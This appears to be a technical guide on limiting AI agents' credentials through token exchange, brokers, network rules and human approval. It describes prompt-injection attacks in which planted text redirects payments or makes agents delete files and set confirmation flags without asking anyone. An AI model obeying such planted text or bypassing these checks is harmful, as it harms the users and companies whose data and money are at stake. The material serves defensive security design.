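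According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, investigators found that hackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The hackers then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' integrations. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used those tokens to export data from Salesforce.

On 20 August, 12 days after the exports began, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens. The alert did not mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). A thief with a working refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens, however short-lived each one is, until someone notices the theft and cancels the underlying grant.

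SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself. They used valid tokens. They also searched the exported data for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. This required only read access, but any keys they found might have let them make changes elsewhere.

It is harder to determine which control would have stopped the hackers. CyberScoop wrote in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how they entered the cloud environment or why the tokens were there. Binding the tokens to keys would have helped if Drift had kept the keys elsewhere, but not if the hackers could have copied both.

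With token exchange, the company does not have to give the accounts-payable agent a refresh token. A job that continues after the clerk has gone home may still need a long-lived grant, which the company can keep in a separate service that the agent cannot access.

### Uber's token for every hop

*Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes how Uber issues short-lived tokens to its internal agents. In the paper's example, an engineer asks an agent to deal with an alert. A second agent finds that the alert is misconfigured, and a third proposes a change to its threshold. Previously, Uber's code repository would have attributed the change to the third agent, with no record of the engineer.

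Uber now handles each call between agents, or from an agent to a tool, as follows:

1. When a team deploys an agent, Uber's AI platform records in a registry which workload may run it.
2. The workload obtains a SPIFFE identity from SPIRE.
3. Before a call, the agent's software requests a token for the next recipient. The token service checks the registry to confirm that this agent belongs on this workload.
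4. The token service adds the agent to a recorded chain of everyone involved so far and issues a token that lasts for minutes.
5. If the recipient is an agent, it verifies the token and makes an exchange of its own before calling anyone else. If the call is for a tool, a gateway verifies the token and checks whether the agent may use that tool.

In the example, the chain that reaches the gateway contains the engineer, the on-call agent and the investigation agent. SPIFFE identifies the workload but not the agent it runs, so without the registry a workload could claim to be running any agent.

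Uber calls its token exchange a customised version of RFC 8693. The standard also allows a token to record a chain of actors, but the earlier actors are included only for logging. A server may base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Mathew and colleagues want rules that take the whole chain into account.

In accounts payable, the MCP server is the current actor when it calls the finance API, and the agent is an earlier one. A finance API that followed the standard could record the agent's name but not use it to apply the agent's €2,000 limit. It could still enforce an amount in the authorization details, because that is one of the main fields. The token service should therefore apply the agent's limit when it issues the token.

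Other systems record delegation differently. In Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), the token lists the agent as the subject and the user as the actor, the reverse of RFC 8693. A finance API built for the standard order would look up the agent's payment limit instead of the clerk's. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no interoperable rules for extending or validating a chain of actors, and proposes six ways to do it. Until the industry settles on one, a company has to test how each product fills in the subject and actor fields.

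Mathew and colleagues report that thousands of internal agents have adopted the system and that the 99th-percentile latency of an exchange is consistently below 40 milliseconds, so at least 99 in 100 exchanges finish within that time. Most values in their graph, which covers 30 March to 2 April 2026, are below 10 milliseconds. Even at 40 milliseconds each, 50 exchanges would add only two seconds to a task, so speed is a weak reason to reuse one long-lived token.

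These figures don't measure how much harm the system has prevented. Mathew and colleagues do not report how many improper calls the gateway refused, how often incidents occurred before and after the change, or the results of any test with a stolen token. They also say that some older agents have yet to move to the standard software for calls between agents. The chain should help investigators identify who started a harmful task, but it would not stop an agent that had followed an injected instruction, because that agent could obtain a valid token for each hop.

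### Tasks stated in ordinary language

A clerk might tell the agent, "Pay what we owe supplier 118 this week, but hold anything that looks odd." The token service can limit the credential to supplier 118, the invoices that the finance system lists as due by Friday, and a maximum total equal to their sum. But no scope or authorization detail corresponds to "looks odd".

Surapani and colleagues point out that planning, retrieved documents, tool results and model-written arguments may all come between a person's request and the final call. If the agent doesn't notice that one invoice charges twice the usual price, the token service will still issue a valid token for it, as long as the invoice is on the list and within the total.

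The agent often cannot name the invoice or the amount until it has read the supplier's text, so the company cannot always set the limits in advance. In those cases, the token service should take the amount from the purchase order and the supplier from the finance system's records, and refuse any request that does not match them.

That comparison catches a false amount, but it can miss other things a careful clerk would find odd, such as a second invoice for work the supplier has already billed under another order. The company can write rules for the cases it anticipates, but for the rest it must rely on the model's judgment or have a person review the payment before the token service issues the write token.

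## Putting a credential broker in front of internal APIs

Short-lived tokens help only where an API accepts them. An older finance system may accept only a permanent key, and a cloud service may issue temporary credentials only to a program that already has a permanent one. The company has to store that permanent credential somewhere, and any program that can read it can do everything it permits. A credential broker is a service between the agent and the API that holds the real credentials and decides whether to use them for each request.

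### What a broker adds to a secrets store

A secrets store, also called a vault, encrypts keys and releases them to programs that prove their identity. It keeps keys out of source code and configuration files, but it can't control a key once a program has fetched it. An agent with a key can reveal it as well as use it, as Jin, Guo and Cheung point out in *CapSeal* (2026). For example, an injected instruction could make the agent email the key to supplier 118.

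A broker checks the request as well as the caller. Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should issue a credential only after the agent has proposed a particular call, so that the decision can take the operation and its arguments into account. The agent needs some credential to make that request, so they propose a separate bootstrap identity that proves which program is asking and permits nothing else. The accounts-payable agent's SPIFFE document could serve as this identity.

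With a broker, the agent never needs to see the real credential. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit had found keys in shell start-up files, widely readable configuration files and the agents' workspaces. The PocketOS agent found its token in a similar place. The new design keeps the keys in a small proxy beside each agent. The agent sends its requests to the proxy without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them.

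A token service that checks each payment before issuing a token already performs part of a broker's function. A broker can apply the same check to systems that do not support token exchange.

### A request in nine steps

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) specifies such a broker in detail. It is an individual IETF draft, which anyone can submit, not a standard. Hartman posted it on 29 March 2026, and it expired on 30 September, apparently without a later version. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), a July draft that expires in January 2027, also keeps the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents.

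Suppose the agent has prepared a payment draft and wants to release €1,840 for invoice 4471. In Hartman's design, the request takes nine steps:

1. The agent writes a "task request envelope", a signed record of who it is, what it wants to do, why, and for how long.
2. It sends the envelope to the policy decision point over a connection on which both sides prove their identity.
3. The policy decision point compares the request with the company's policy and the agent's usual behaviour. It approves the request, refuses it or passes it to a person.
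4. If it approves, it sends a signed decision to the credential delivery point.
5. The credential delivery point fetches the company's long-lived finance credential from the vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token, and erases its copy of the credential.
6. The agent receives the token, which works only with the agent's own cryptographic key.
7. The agent calls the finance API with the token.
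8. The token expires. The agent cannot renew it and must prove its identity again to get another.
9. An append-only log keeps a record of the whole chain.

In accounts payable, the MCP server calls the finance API, so it would submit the envelope on the agent's behalf and receive the token. The program running the model would then never hold a finance credential.

The main part of the envelope might look like this:

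```json
{
  "target": {
    "service": "finance",
    "action": "release_payment",
    "resource": "draft-5520",
    "scope": ["payments:release"]
  },
  "justification": {
    "task_id": "clerk-27/invoice-4471",
    "description": "Invoice matches purchase order"
  },
  "ttl_seconds": 60
}
```

Hartman's format has no field for an amount or a bank account, so the policy decision point could approve the release of draft 5520 without checking how much money it would send. The company could add an amount field, but the agent would then supply the number. Looking up the draft in the finance system is safer, but the policy decision point would need a read-only credential to do so, a small exception to Hartman's rule that it holds no credentials.

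### Why the component that decides holds no keys

The policy decision point has to process text from an untrusted agent, so it is the part of the broker most exposed to attack. Hartman gives it no access to the vault, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it does not also get the finance key. The credential delivery point can reach the keys, but it acts only on signed decisions and makes no policy decisions itself, so an agent cannot influence it by wording a request cleverly.

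According to Hartman, compromising one component does not compromise the other. This applies more to stealing keys than to misusing them. An attacker who controls the policy decision point can sign approvals, and the credential delivery point will issue tokens for them. Those tokens expire quickly, but one is enough to release a payment. An attacker who controls the credential delivery point doesn't need approvals, because they can read a key from memory while the component uses it to obtain a token. Hartman rates this threat as critical and accepts that the brief exposure is unavoidable when a broker issues tokens this way.

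The company can limit the damage in both cases by restricting the broker's own finance account. If no agent should change bank details, that account should not have permission to change them either.

### Proxying, minting and lending

Obtaining a short-lived token for the agent, as in the nine steps, is called minting. Hartman also describes two alternatives. The broker can proxy the call by attaching the real credential to the agent's request and forwarding it, or it can lend the agent the real key and revoke it when the task ends.

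| | Proxy the call | Mint a token | Lend the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | Only a credential for the broker | A temporary credential for the API | The real key, until the broker revokes it |
| Added latency | An extra hop on every call | One request per token | None on the call itself |
| Compatibility | Any API whose format the proxy can handle | APIs that support short-lived tokens | Any API that lets the broker revoke keys |
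| If something fails | A broker outage stops every call | An outage stops new tokens, while existing ones work until they expire | If revocation fails, the key stays valid indefinitely |

Hartman recommends minting wherever the API supports it, discourages lending except for old systems with no alternative, and uses proxying mainly for APIs that cannot check key binding themselves. There is little reason to lend a permanent key, since a proxy can also handle an API that accepts nothing else. Revoking a lent key after each task would also cut off any other programs that share it.

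Hartman rates proxying as high-latency and minting as low-latency, but the difference depends on how many calls each token covers. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) reports measurements from a prototype that controls changes to cloud infrastructure. A simple policy proxy added about 8 milliseconds to a typical call, while minting a token took 12 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 47 on Amazon's cloud. On those figures, five proxied calls to Amazon would add about 41 milliseconds in total, less than the 47 for minting one token, but six would add about 49. Proxying can therefore be faster for a single write, while minting is faster for a long series of lookups.

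The full prototype added 28 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 137 on Amazon's cloud. More than half of the Amazon delay came from checking whether the system had changed since the approval. The authorization decision itself takes almost no time. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports 2.6 microseconds per authorization in a small broker running on a laptop without a network. Even 137 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds an agent's model may take to reply.

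Minting also depends on the credential lifetimes a provider offers. The shortest session that He and Yu could request from Amazon was 900 seconds, far longer than a single change needs. They combined the two methods by having a proxy use the temporary credentials and check each request's contents before forwarding it.

For the accounts-payable agent, a reasonable choice for each tool would be:

| Tool | Method | Reason |
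|---|---|---|
| `get_invoice`, `get_purchase_order`, `search_suppliers` | Mint one read token per task | The agent makes many lookups, and the token cannot change a record |
| `create_payment_draft` | Mint a token for one invoice | Staff can delete a wrong draft before anyone releases it |
| `release_payment` | Proxy | The broker can check the amount and account in the actual request, and leaves no payment credential with the caller |
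| `update_bank_details` | None | Paying an invoice does not require it |
| `email_supplier` | Proxy | The broker can compare the recipient with the address on file |

Proxying `release_payment` departs from Hartman's preference for minting. A minted token is safe for payments only if the finance API enforces the supplier, amount and number of uses written in it, and many APIs don't. The proxy can apply those limits itself. If the finance API also enforces limits written in tokens, the proxy can obtain such a token and attach it to the request, so that both the proxy and the API check the payment. A company that worries more about leaks could also proxy `search_suppliers` and cap the number of records it returns.

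### Why the agent's stated reason does not count

The policy decision point uses the agent's identity, the requested operation and the agent's past behaviour. The envelope also includes the agent's reason for the request, but Hartman forbids the policy decision point from considering it, because a deceived agent can give a convincing reason for a harmful call, such as "supplier 118 has changed banks and needs its new details on file before payment". If another language model judged that reason, the attacker could try to deceive that model too. The stated reason stays in the log, where an investigator can later compare it with the clerk's request.

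Manipulated justifications remain a risk even if developers follow the specification, because the design shows justifications to the people who approve riskier requests, and a persuasive sentence can mislead them too. Hartman's conclusion that no such risk remains is therefore too optimistic.

Ignoring the justification also means ignoring the reference to the clerk's task, which is in the same part of the envelope and which Hartman does not list among the grounds for approval. Without that reference, the broker cannot distinguish a payment the clerk requested from one that nobody requested. The company can solve this by having the host, rather than the agent, tell the broker which invoice the clerk selected.

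In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the agent instead declares an intent, which the policy must permit. This adds little protection by itself, because a deceived agent can declare any intent the policy allows. But the system also tracks where each argument came from, much as Surapani and colleagues propose. Policy authors mark the user's instruction and certain application data as trusted, and text retrieved from documents as untrusted, so the broker can reject a recipient that appeared only in a document. The broker also refuses a permission that would complete a forbidden combination within one session. In accounts payable, a company could use such a rule to stop an agent that has read competitors' prices from emailing a supplier.

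### The Corvic test

Corvic AI tested its own broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. Agent code running in the vault's sandbox names a connector, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's address (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*). The team ran two experiments, each with one connector, and defined the expected result of every probe in advance.

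The probes looked for credentials in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the requests the code prepared. The code also called three services that repeat back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would send a credential to the wrong address. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no key. With the same connector attached, a request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, as it should have. All 16 probes gave the expected results.

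The other connector, for the economic database FRED, failed because the vault was configured to send the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. The failed request did not disclose the key. Kenney and colleagues scored functionality separately from security, so this failure did not lower the result of 16 out of 16. Still, a company moving its keys into a broker should test each connection, since one of the two connectors here failed.

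The product's makers ran this test, which was small and used only reads. It did not cover redirects, and a proxy that follows a redirect could send the key to another address. It also did not include an established set of prompt-injection attacks. Kenney and colleagues consider running such a set the most valuable next step.

They also scored several threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of one to five. The scores are their own judgments, not measurements:

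| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Code finds a key where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
| Injected text in retrieved content redirects the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The score for excessive permissions falls least because hiding a key doesn't change what the API accepts. If the vault holds a key with full finance permissions, the broker becomes another confused deputy. The vault attaches the key to whatever the agent requests, so the injected sentence in invoice 4471 can still redirect supplier 118's payments.

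The proxy in *Caging the Agents* has the same limitation. An attacker who takes over an agent gains access to the proxy instead of the keys. The proxy limits the rate, destination and size of requests, but a change of bank details is a single small request to a permitted address.

Narrower permissions make more difference. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled an agent that was doing part of another agent's task. With a broad credential, the attacker could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. When the broker issued permission only for the assigned part, the attacker could reach an average of 1.5 actions. That average depends on how few actions each simulated task needed, and one permitted action can still be a fraudulent payment. They also found that a stolen token still worked if the attacker could present the agent's workload identity.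 Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

### HashiCorp's design

HashiCorp, which makes the secrets store Vault, documents a simpler arrangement. In Lynch and Panchal's *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, the agent exchanges the user's login token for one that identifies both the user and the agent, and sends it to the MCP server. The server presents this token to Vault, which maps the user's groups to a policy and creates temporary database credentials. The server runs the query with these credentials and returns only the result to the agent.

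As in Hartman's design, the agent never holds the permanent credential. But Vault both decides whether to grant access and issues the credentials, so a serious flaw in it could expose the policy and the keys together. Combining the two jobs does leave the company with fewer components to build and run. A more important difference for controlling writes is that Vault bases its decision on the user's groups and the agent's identity, not on the particular tool call, so it can't distinguish between a server that will read a product list and one that will overwrite it.

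In the guide's own example log, a user named Bob asks the agent to "list all products", and Vault issues credentials from a role called `readwrite` because Bob's group has that role, even though the request only needs read access. In another example in the guide, the agent asks for a token to read products and receives one that also permits writing and deleting.

A company could add a read-only role and have the lookup tools request it. This would protect against a badly written query, but not against an attacker who controls the server, because Bob's policy would still let the server request the `readwrite` role. The company could fix this by running lookups and writes on separate servers with separate identities in Vault.

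Lynch and Panchal also describe a trade-off in how Vault supplies database credentials. If several sessions share a password that Vault changes periodically, the database log may not show who made a change. Fresh credentials for each request solve this, but then every request depends on Vault being available.

### The broker as a target

A broker holds all the keys that would otherwise be spread across many agents. The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM show the danger of this. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies use to send requests to AI model providers, so it often holds keys for many of them.

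On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The added code searched the machines that installed it for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent any it found to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. Customers using the official container image avoided the attack because that image pins the version of every package it installs.

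The attackers appear to have entered through Trivy, a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that a compromised copy of the scanner ran in an environment where it could read LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, which it did not need. LiteLLM has since begun replacing them with short-lived ones.

Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign, of which the LiteLLM attack was only one part, took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach through the LiteLLM attack that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

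Hartman uses the case to argue for a broker. The case supports removing long-lived keys from agents, but malicious code inside a broker could also take every key that passes through it. The company should therefore give the broker few dependencies, pin their versions and isolate it from other software.

In April, a second problem affected the gateway more directly. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, describe a flaw in the code that checked callers' keys. An attacker could send a specially written key that made the gateway run the attacker's database query before it identified the caller. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including the clean version LiteLLM released after the March attack.

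SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attacks began 36 hours after the flaw appeared in a public database of security advisories. The attackers targeted the tables holding provider credentials and configuration secrets. The security firm Sysdig observed the attempts but did not report a confirmed compromise. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) records that on 8 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

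Hartman's separation of duties would help against this kind of flaw. A policy decision point with the same fault might expose the company's rules, but it could not reach the table of keys. The separation would not have helped against the malicious package in March if someone had installed that package on the credential delivery point.

### When the broker should refuse

If the broker fails, the agent loses access to everything behind it. Hartman lists a single point of failure as a weakness of proxying but not of minting. However, minting only delays the loss of access, because an agent with a two-minute token needs a new one when it expires. He and Yu acknowledge that an outage of their broker blocks every change an agent tries to make. They also found that Amazon's token service began rejecting requests once the prototype reached about 240 a second, so even a working broker may be unable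 to get tokens for agents.

Hartman's rule is that the broker should issue nothing when it cannot make or record a decision:

| Unavailable component | What the broker does |
|---|---|
| Policy decision point, credential delivery point or vault | Issues no credentials |
| Audit log | Issues no credentials |
| Approval service | Continues with low-risk requests and refuses the rest |
| Identity service | Accepts agents that already have a valid identity, but no new ones |

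The last row leaves a gap, because an agent's identity lasts an hour by default. He and Yu's prototype shortens this gap by checking every five seconds whether an administrator has revoked permissions. It refuses all changes if it cannot get an answer before its stored copy expires. In their test, revocations took effect within 5.2 seconds.

The broker also has to refuse some requests when every component is working. For accounts payable, it should refuse a request if:

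- it cannot verify the agent, or the clerk the agent claims to represent
- nobody has classified the operation
- the supplier, amount or bank account differs from the finance system's records
- the task has used up its permitted number or total of payments
- the payment needs a person's approval and does not have it
- neither the API nor the broker can enforce one of the required limits.

The last condition comes from He and Yu, whose broker checks it before obtaining a credential. For example, if the finance API offers only tokens that allow any payment, the broker should proxy the call or refuse it.

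When the broker refuses an invoice payment, a clerk can still make it by hand, so the refusal usually just delays the payment. A refusal can do more harm when an agent is repairing a production service that customers depend on. Hartman allows an emergency override that needs two people, stays in the log, expires after 30 minutes by default and leads to a review. Without a workable override, staff under pressure may create an undocumented one, which Hartman treats as a threat in itself. The agent must also have no access to the override's credentials.

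### Routes around the broker

A broker controls only the requests that reach it. If an old finance key remains in a file that the agent can read, the agent can call the finance API directly. Hartman therefore wants the network to enforce the route, instead of relying on the agent to use it. For accounts payable, the rules might be:

| From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's host | MCP server and model provider | Allow |
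| Agent's host | Vault and finance API | Block |
| Agent's host | Any other address | Block unless the company has listed it |
| MCP server | Broker | Allow |
| MCP server | Finance API's address for lookups and drafts | Allow |
| MCP server | Finance API's address for payments | Block |
| Credential delivery point | Vault | Allow |
| Broker's proxy | Finance API's address for payments | Allow |

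Hartman's draft recommends minting, in which the agent calls the service directly, but it also recommends blocking direct connections between agents and brokered services. The two finance addresses deal with this inconsistency by letting the MCP server use its minted tokens for lookups and drafts while giving it no route to the payment operations. If the finance API has only one address, the company can route the server's traffic through a component that checks every request for a token from the broker, an option Hartman also lists.

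Network rules can have gaps, so the finance API should also refuse payments from any identity other than the broker's and those of authorized staff. A similar condition is central to He and Yu's design. Unless the API rejects changes by agents, developers' machines and ordinary service accounts, an agent that finds an old key can bypass every check in the broker. If the API rejects them, the agent may still be able to read data with the key, but it cannot release a payment.

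NVIDIA's reference design for companies combines several of these controls. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* allows an action only if the network permits the destination, the service accepts the credential, and policy allows that type of action. A proxy holds the credentials and adds them to requests as they leave the agent's environment. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* requires all traffic to the corporate network to pass through a separate access broker, and calls the effect of a second route "bypass-everything".

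If the proxy runs on the same machine as the agent, an intruder who gains full control of that machine may be able to read the keys from its memory. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* allows the proxy to run elsewhere for this reason, and its version for regulated industries does so. Companies may have to wait for credential proxying, because NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* places it in a second phase and describes only the first as something customers can deploy today.

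The company will miss some routes around the broker when it sets up its rules. Hartman recommends comparing the target API's log with the broker's, since a call that appears only in the API's log must have bypassed the broker. The company can also plant fake keys where an agent or intruder might look. No legitimate program should use these keys, so any attempt to use one is a reason to end the session and investigate.

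## Getting human approval before a write

A broker can compare a payment with the finance system's records, but it cannot judge whether the payment makes sense, so the company will want a person to decide on some writes. An approval is a decision made outside the model that permits a particular write. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study of coding agents, argues that every routine request uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a dangerous one, so asking about more actions can let more harm through. The company therefore has to choose which writes are worth interrupting a person for.

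### Which writes need a person

Amount is the easiest criterion to measure, but an agent can get around a simple threshold by splitting a €6,000 payment into four of €1,500. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) calls this threshold splitting. The limit should therefore apply to each supplier's daily total as well as to each payment.

Whether a write is reversible can matter more than the amount of money involved, because a wrong draft is easy to delete but a payment or an email may be impossible to take back. The sensitivity of the data matters too, since one change to a supplier's bank details affects every later payment to that supplier.

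The last criterion is whether the write departs from normal use. Examples are a supplier's first invoice, an amount three times the usual one, and a payment to an account that someone changed last week. Software can detect all of these from the finance system's history.

People who supervise agents already use similar criteria. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These habits are self-reported, and the survey didn't measure which criteria catch the most harm.

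### Three tiers for the invoice tools

Hartman's broker design has three approval tiers: automatic for low-risk requests within the agent's usual behaviour, a person's approval for moderate risk, and approval with strong re-authentication for high-risk or destructive actions. For accounts payable, the company might divide the writes like this:

| Tier | Writes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Payment drafts; releases up to €200 when the invoice, order and delivery record agree, to a total of €1,000 a day | The broker, under fixed rules |
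| Responsible owner | Other releases up to the agent's €2,000 limit; emails to suppliers | A named person in finance |
| Strong re-authentication | Any release to a new supplier, or to an account that changed in the past 30 days | A finance manager, using a passkey |

When a payment matches more than one tier, the strictest applies, so a €150 payment to a new account still needs the manager's approval. Invoice 4471, at €1,840, goes to the responsible owner for approval. `update_bank_details` is absent because the broker gives this agent no way to call it. A company that lets an agent propose changes to bank details should put them in the strictest tier and have someone confirm each one by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

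Hartman sends each request to the owner of the agent or of the service it affects, not to a shared queue. For payments, the finance team is the better choice, because the agent's owner may be an engineer who does not know what supplier 118 normally charges. The approver of a larger payment should also be someone other than the clerk who requested it, following the separation of duties in the Clark–Wilson model.

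If nobody answers within five minutes, Hartman's broker denies the request. A manager in a meeting may miss that deadline, but the company can extend it or pass the request to a deputy. A denial does little harm here because the draft stays in the system.

For the strictest tier, Hartman requires a passkey or security key and rules out codes from text messages or authenticator apps. A passkey is a cryptographic key held on the approver's device. An attacker can trick someone into typing a code into the wrong page and then use the code for another request, but a passkey works only with the site that registered it.

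The approval must also come through a channel the agent cannot control. Kodathala and colleagues recount a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the unauthorized person who had requested the reset, in the same conversation. In their own experiments, using a second device added no measurable protection over a confirmation shown by trusted code on the agent's machine. A second device should help mainly when an attacker controls that machine.

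### What the approver should see

A prompt that names only the tool gives the approver almost nothing to check:

```text
The agent wants to use release_payment. Allow?
```

A useful request shows the exact change, the target, the amount and who asked for it:

```text
RELEASE PAYMENT DRAFT 5520
Amount        €1,840.00
To            Supplier 118, account ending 3021
Account       On file since March 2023
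For           Invoice 4471; matches order and delivery record
Requested by  clerk-27, 3 December, 13:58
Agent         accounts-payable
Paid today    €0.00 to this supplier before this payment

Agent's explanation (unverified): "Invoice matches purchase order"
```

European payment rules set a similar minimum for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval is valid only for that amount and payee. The account number also belongs on the approval card, as it does in a payment token, in case someone has changed the supplier's bank details.

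Ordinary code should fill in the card from the proposed call and the finance system's records. If the agent writes it, a deceived agent can leave out the part that matters. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers and no human participants. In one attack, an agent tried to email a report to the user's boss and secretly copy in an attacker. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when trusted code listed both recipients. Across all the attacks, the trusted card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

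Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the display on people. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, so the problem is visible only in the file's history. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

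| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instruction and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding facts produced most of the improvement. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

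An approval prompt can show an action in full without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 that involved prompts showing a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A narrow tool such as `release_payment` avoids this problem because its few arguments determine what it does.

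### How often MCP software asks anyone

In much MCP software, nobody sees an approval prompt from either the host or the server. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the two points at which a person could be asked. The host can prompt the user before it forwards a call. The server can use elicitation, a structured question that the host relays to the user if it supports the feature. If it doesn't, the specification leaves the server's developer to decide whether the call goes ahead.

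For the server side, the researchers took the 200 code repositories with the most stars in the official MCP registry and drew another 800 at random from the other eligible ones. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Software flagged likely candidates, and language models then analyzed the code of 366 of them and classified 269 as destructive. Two human annotators checked 60 tools and agreed with the models' confirmation category for 58.

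The software had missed most destructive tools, so the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and adjusted their estimates. They put the share of destructive tools with no server-side confirmation at 90%, with a 95% interval of 82–95%:

| Confirmation on the server | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None, and no destructive annotation | 70% |
| A destructive annotation only | 20% |
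| A flag or token that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks a person if the host can relay the question, otherwise runs | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

Servers that do request human approval can often proceed without it. The researchers found 168 tools that use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the request to the user, 100 of them accept a flag from the model instead, 30 proceed without either, and 38 refuse.

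Of 41 popular open-source hosts, 32 had no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 software kits for building agents. Seven hosts prompted before ordinary calls, one decided from the tool's annotations, and one used a language model to classify calls. Some developers assume that the other side will ask for approval. One mapping server, according to its instructions, skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

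Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in the coded sample with each application. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which the researchers assessed from documentation, lowered the figure to 47.5%. Both figures are shares of possible combinations under default settings, not of real calls. A company can switch approval on, but a developer who builds the accounts-payable agent with one of the 16 kits will have no approval step until they add one.

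### Why a flag the model sets is not an approval

The researchers also tested what happens when a model reads a planted instruction and nobody has to approve its actions. A user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one titled "old draft". The list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Each of five low-cost models did the task 240 times, across four software kits, four styles of planted text and three server conditions. Four of the models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of their 960 combined runs, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did.

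In one condition, the server had only a destructive annotation, and all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. In the other two, the server refused to delete anything unless the call included `confirm=true`. When the planted text mentioned this flag, 172 of 175 attempts succeeded. When it did not, the models still found the flag in the tool's description or the server's refusal, and 127 of 169 attempts succeeded.

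The flag fails because the same model that proposes the write also fills in the confirmation. An injected sentence that leads a model to release a payment can also lead it to set `confirm=true`. Even DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which followed none of the planted instructions, set the flag on its first call without asking the user in 135 of 160 runs when deleting the note the user had named. A flag may prompt a model to reconsider, but the server cannot tell from `confirm=true` whether a person approved the write.

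Newer and larger models resist planted text much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test of 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. Even without an approval step, the attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models. The 479 deletions are therefore a poor estimate of how often a leading model would be deceived, but whichever model is used, the flag would not bring a human into the decision.

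### The price of prompting for everything

Yao and colleagues calculated how the results for the 25 applications would change under different defaults. The last column covers tools that the software flagged as possibly destructive but the coders judged harmless:

| Default | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
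| Current | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
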